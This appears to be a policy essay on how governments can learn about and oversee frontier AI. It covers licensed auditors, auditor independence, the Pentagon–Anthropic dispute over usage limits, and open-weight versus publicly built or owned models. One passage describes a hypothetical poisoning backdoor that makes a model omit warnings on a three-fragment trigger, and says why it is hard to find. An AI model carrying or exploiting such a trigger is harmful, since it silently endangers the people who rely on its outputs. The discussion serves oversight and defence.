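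Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, propose giving the government more control. It would decide what results it wanted, for example on child safety, and license private organisations to verify them. These organisations would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke the licence of any that proved misleading or lost its independence. A bill in Ohio would reward developers who take part. If they were sued, the court would presume they had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

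The threat of losing a licence should discourage obvious negligence. But Hadfield and Freedman want several verifiers to compete, and if developers choose among them, a verifier could attract business by being slightly more lenient than its rivals. A lenient audit would also give the developer some protection in court. The article does not explain how the government would notice standards gradually declining. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model.

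### Can the checkers stay independent?

According to the capture objection, anyone who works closely with a company will come to depend on it. An auditor may depend on its fees, an evaluator on its permission to return, and an expert on the chance of a job there. METR's experience shows that refusing payment does not remove the problem, because investigators still have a reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back.

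The most direct answer, drawn from nuclear regulation, is to have developers pay for audits without letting them choose the auditors. A public body could charge every large developer a fee, assign each one an auditor from an approved list, and rotate the auditors every few years. Only that body could dismiss them. If the accord's six companies each had one level 2 audit a year, the total would be about $6 million at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. This is a small sum for the companies but more than half of CAISI's regular yearly budget. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the audited company only from level 3 upwards. The German evidence is a reason to require it at lower levels too, since the banks' estimates were least reliable where the banks had most to gain.

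An independent auditor also needs a right to information the company would prefer not to share. The FAA's engineers did not ask for the revised assessment of MCAS because they did not know the software had changed. A developer should therefore have to report significant changes and unfavourable test results without being asked, and the auditor should be able to sample the underlying records. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason. The company should be able to correct errors and remove secrets from the published version, but a regulator should receive the full report.

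Strict independence rules could leave auditors unable to find much, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor may hold no direct stake in the audited company, but specialists with disclosed interests may do limited technical work under the lead auditor's supervision.

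The government also has to be able to judge the auditor's work. Otherwise real authority passes from the developer to the auditor, and officials approve whatever the auditor recommends. Judging an audit takes fewer people than carrying one out. Government testers could repeat a small random sample of each auditor's tests, without telling the auditor beforehand which ones, and investigate any auditor whose results were consistently more favourable than their own.

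## Should the state close the gap, and how?

Testers, legal duties and auditors can help a government learn more about AI systems, but they don't settle who should decide how the government uses those systems. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) replies that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when he closes them at random and demands bribes. Wiblin is defending himself, since he has called for more government oversight of AI for years. But his example is a good one, because a government can likewise have the power to inspect a model without having the power to use it however it likes.

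### Elected leaders should decide

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks a supplier should not add rules to those that Congress and the agencies have already made. He says the department will not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, goes further and says that a defence company that wants to be stricter than the law about whom it sells to does "not believe in this democratic experiment" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026).

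Their main premise is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Luckey adds that harmless-looking contract terms can contain policy decisions. If a contract forbids the military to target innocent civilians, somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and a company that enforces the clause gets a say in both. Recalling the negotiations in Pirate Wires, Michael also gives a practical reason: "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department." If the department needs the company's permission in every case the contract didn't foresee, the company makes those decisions.

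The strongest objection is that the law may not have caught up with the technology. A government agency can legally buy data about Americans' movements and political affiliations from private firms. This mattered less when nobody had the staff to go through it all. David Bader, a computer scientist, says in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that AI has made it trivial to build profiles of millions of people, which used to be computationally impractical. Michael answers that the country has robust surveillance laws that went through the democratic process. That process makes the laws legitimate, but the legislators who passed them may not have foreseen this use.

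His answer is weaker on autonomous weapons because it relies on regulations the Pentagon issued itself. A future secretary could rewrite them without a vote in Congress, so the department that wants to use the weapons would also set the limits on them.

Public opinion is also a problem for this position. In a YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites, Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. But a poll lacks the authority of an election, and the respondents had probably not thought about an officer who needs an exception in the middle of an operation. Wiblin's better argument is that democracy lets elected leaders decide about national security but does not oblige anyone to sell them whatever they demand. Michael and Luckey make a good case for letting the Pentagon turn away a supplier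 that insists on limits, but they do not show that it may also punish the supplier.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, defends the Pentagon by arguing that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, no government will let a private company control it independently. Wiblin accepts that this may be right as a prediction, but not that it justifies what the Pentagon did. He also doubts that it explains what happened, because a government worried about private control of AI would have acted against the whole industry, and this one offered Anthropic's rivals looser terms.

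### Developers should keep some limits

Hours after Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, Amodei defended Anthropic's limits in an interview with CBS News (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). "I think we are a good judge of what our models can do reliably," he said. The interviewer pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military how to use its aircraft. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft fairly well because aircraft have existed for a long time, while the computing used for AI models doubles every four months. He said the company had to draw a line until Congress acted, but agreed that the decision belonged to Congress in the long run.

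A former AI adviser in the Trump White House gives the main objection in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*. He says that Amodei "does not get to decide when autonomous lethal weapons are ready" and that the decision belongs to political leaders. He thinks the Pentagon was entitled to refuse the restrictions and objects only to the punishment that followed.

Amodei's point about reliability is a good reason for Anthropic to warn the Pentagon, but a poor one for giving the company a permanent veto. Once officials have seen the failed tests and can repeat them, the company's better knowledge no longer justifies letting it decide. Amodei seems to accept some of this. He does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and he says Anthropic offered to develop prototypes with the Pentagon in a closed testing environment. By his account, officials were interested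 only if they could do whatever they wanted from the beginning.

The terms of such a limit should also specify how it ends. When the interviewer asked what would happen if the technology kept advancing faster than Congress could respond, Amodei said that Congress only needs to catch up once, on a few important issues. But Congress may never act, and then a temporary limit would last as long as the company chose. The two sides could instead agree that the limit on weapons will end when the system reaches a stated error rate in tests run by the Pentagon. Tests could not settle the disagreement over the surveillance limit, because it is about policy.

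### The state should rebuild its own capacity

Toh and Mullins think this argument between a company and a department distracts from the military's dependence on the company and its rivals. They call reversing that dependence "essential to restoring democratic control". They would start with the systems that hold and organise battlefield data, because models learn from these systems and draw on them for intelligence. The Pentagon would still buy commercial technology but would employ people who can build, maintain and oversee the most important parts.

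Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the government should take over anything. Nobody knows how powerful AI will become or which rules it will need. Skilled institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until it is certain may lack skilled staff when it needs them. They propose information-gathering powers, staff who can test models, secure channels for disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the companies very little.

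One objection is cost, and Toh and Mullins admit that the government would have to "absorb the inefficiencies and upfront costs" of acquiring the expertise. Pay and hiring speed are harder problems. A presidential memorandum creates a reserve of outside experts for national security, which Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reads as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI talent it would need in a crisis. The group also follows two invented applicants through the Pentagon's hiring process to show where good candidates are likely to give up.

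Meanwhile, existing oversight capacity has been shrinking in places. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a Pentagon office dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and did not adapt its methods to models that change every few months. The article concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required.

AI may make part of the job cheaper. Green (2026), in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, describes an Army pilot programme that gave a few hundred soldiers and civilians access to AI agents and a secure place to write software. Green used them to organise about 60,000 pages of procurement law and regulations so that other AI tools could search them. He thinks the Pentagon could now build nearly all its own software for a fraction of what it spends, while still renting the AI models.

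One enthusiast's pilot is too little evidence for such a large claim, and a tool for searching regulations is much easier to build than one for directing missiles. But his proposal fits well with Toh and Mullins's. The military would own its data systems and the software around them, which make it hard to leave a vendor, and others would do the expensive work of training models. The military would still have to find out how each rented model behaves.

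### Some distance protects citizens

A government that wanted to spy on its whole population used to need thousands of people to listen, read and file reports, any of whom could refuse, leak or work slowly. AI could do much of this work with very few people. In the CBS interview, Amodei imagined ten million drones under the control of one person or a small group, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". On this view, a company that can refuse the government partly replaces the check those people provided.

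The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as summarised in Web Directions' *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, argues that much of the surveillance the law allows is now too expensive to carry out, and that AI will remove that obstacle. He worries that extensive regulation of AI could give the state control over the future of civilisation, so he would regulate specific destructive uses instead. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* also defends limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The group signed a letter in which more than 30 former senior defence officials and technology policy leaders called the Pentagon's actions a "dangerous precedent". Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

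But a company is a poor guardian of citizens' rights. Citizens did not elect it, it answers to its owners, and its refusal protects them only until a competitor accepts. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's image as a hero to civil libertarians may be worth more to it than the contracts it lost. Other companies gain more from staying close to the government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that defence technology contractors working on AI have donated generously to elected officials.

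Prussian officials also checked a powerful ruler when they ignored Frederick the Great's decrees, and they did so to preserve serfdom. Keeping a government dependent on people it cannot supervise obstructs its good decisions as well as its bad ones. It would also leave the official at the veterans' hospital unable to protect her patients.

Dividing knowledge and authority within the state would better address Patel's worry. An inspector outside the military chain of command, with no power to give orders, could examine a surveillance system and report to Congress, and a judge could stop its use. This works only if the president cannot silence the inspector. The American record is discouraging, since in June 2026 the administration stopped its own testing centre from publishing. As long as that can happen, a company's freedom to refuse has some value as a backup.

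### What each route would reveal

A government that wants to depend less on one developer can rent models from several, run a model on its own computers, build its own model or buy a stake in the company. The table shows what officials would learn from each option.

| Route | What officials could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | How different models handle the same work | Why each one fails, and which faults they share |
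| Open-weight model on government computers | Which version is running, what happens inside it and how it responds to retraining | What went into its training and which tests it failed |
| Publicly built model | The training data and the decisions behind it | Why the finished model acts as it does, and what stronger commercial models can do |
| Minority public stake | What other shareholders learn | Nearly everything technical |
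| Full public ownership | Anything in the company's records | What its staff do not know or do not report |

### Several suppliers

Michael said on a podcast that the Pentagon's reliance on Claude alarmed him after the raid in Venezuela. According to Fortune (2026), he asked what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during "the next fight like this one". The department has since made agreements with many more companies. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) lists SpaceX for connectivity, Nvidia for computing hardware, OpenAI and Google for frontier models, Reflection for open-weight models, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon for running the models at scale.

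The list is long, but several companies on it could not replace one another. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI if Google stopped supplying models, but not if SpaceX stopped supplying connections.

Where real substitutes exist, a customer can find errors by comparing their outputs. Suppose the hospital gives the same 3,000 records to two models, and each omits an allergy from 30 of the summaries. If their errors are unrelated, both will omit the allergy from the same record less than once on average, and the staff can find nearly all the omissions by checking where the summaries differ. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may share errors. If half of each model's errors are shared, the comparison will miss the omissions in 15 records without the staff knowing. Adding a third supplier helps only if its model makes different mistakes.

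### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Pentagon has already deployed dozens of them, according to Schneier on Security. Having the weights makes better tests possible, but nobody can tell by reading them whether a model will follow the government's rules of engagement. The commentary in Federal News Network is therefore too optimistic when it calls such models inspectable and says they let the government test for bias and enforce those rules.

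A government that uses open models also gives up some capability, though the two that AISI tested in July were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities. The gap may be wider or narrower in medicine or translation. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the leaders, and many agencies were satisfied last winter with the models then available. A seven-month delay matters little for summarising records, but it could matter a great deal for defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model.

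An agency also has to consider where the model comes from. Federal News Network notes that Chinese open models are already spreading through software worldwide, and a defence ministry may not want to rely on one even if it runs on the ministry's computers.

### A hospital that holds the weights

Suppose the official at the veterans' hospital replaces her rented system with an open-weight model. Her staff download it onto the hospital's servers and record its checksum, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Nobody outside the hospital can update or withdraw the model, and the patients' records never leave the building. If doctors discover an omission next year, the staff can run the same version on the same record.

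The official's staff test 3,000 records and find that the model often leaves out allergies from one kind of old military form. With a rented model, she would report the fault to the developer and wait. Because she has the weights, her staff can train a probe on the model's internal activity. The probe can distinguish forms that mention an allergy from forms that don't, so the model probably encodes the allergy but omits it when writing the summary. The staff retrain the model on a few hundred corrected summaries and test it again on forms they had set aside. If the omissions have become rare, the staff have fixed a fault that the developer may not know about.

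Other questions are harder to answer. Suppose the model answers 92 percent of a public set of medical questions correctly, but only 78 percent of 200 new questions of about the same difficulty written by the hospital's doctors. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the model probably saw the public questions in training and owes part of its higher score to memory. The developer could confirm this from its records, but the hospital can only infer it.

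A deliberate trap would be much harder to find. Suppose somebody planted documents in the training data that taught the model to omit every warning when three particular word fragments appear in a row. A vocabulary of 100,000 fragments allows 10¹⁵ such sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 32,000 years. White-box methods can search far more efficiently, but they cannot guarantee that no trap exists. The staff could use records of where the training documents came from to identify suspect sources, although the developer may have been fooled as well.

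The hospital also has no right to the training records and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have. It has no contract with the developer, and GSA's new clause does not bind the developer. If another user discovers a flaw, nobody has to tell the hospital. Its staff now also do the maintenance that a vendor used to do.

The official still has most of what she needs for this job. Missing allergies are common enough for her staff to count, and they can measure whether a repair worked. A ministry that wanted a model to help select military targets should not accept the same arrangement, because an enemy would have good reason to plant a hidden flaw in the model. The ministry would need to know how the developer trained the model, or train one itself.

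### Publicly built models

Some public bodies train their own AI models or fund others to build them. Two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The Dutch government provided €13.5 million in 2023 to build a language model called GPT-NL. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the non-profit Allen Institute for AI to build open scientific models, with Nvidia paying slightly more than half.

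The American project's whole budget is about 0.06 percent of the $250 billion that companies invested in AI of all kinds in 2024. A government should not expect to match the leading developers on such a budget, but it could still get a model good enough for many office tasks, with training data that officials can search when something goes wrong. It would also get people who have trained a large model, and who would therefore understand the choices involved and know what to ask a commercial developer. That knowledge may be more useful to the state than the model.

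Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from the power of big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that this confuses state control with technological sovereignty, which means that a country governs its own data and can verify the systems it relies on. Private Italian or European companies could in theory provide that. The distinction is useful because a ministry that cannot inspect a foreign company's model would be no better able to inspect one from an equally secretive domestic company.

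### Public ownership

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Sam Altman was reportedly floating a similar idea, in which each leading company would give 5 percent of its shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Wilkins and Tucker argue that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits (*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, 2026).

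A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in the autumn. But owning shares gives a government little knowledge of the company. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on the board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. A similar stake in OpenAI would not entitle officials to see failed tests. It would also give the government a financial reason to let a doubtful model go on sale, because a delay would reduce the value of its shares.

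*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for a complete state takeover because AI "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, suspects some companies might welcome it. According to Il Foglio, he told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI talk about government intervention partly to escape lawsuits and secure their finances. Karp sells software to the same governments, so he is hardly neutral, but a state that bought a developer would probably take on its legal and financial problems too.

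Nationalisation would give officials the right to inspect every company file, including training records and unreleased test results. They would still need the company's engineers to explain the files, and some engineers might leave for a foreign or private competitor. Those who stayed would know far more about the models than the minister responsible, as Weber would have expected. The minister could dismiss them, unlike a private company's staff, but would first need to find someone else who understood the models.
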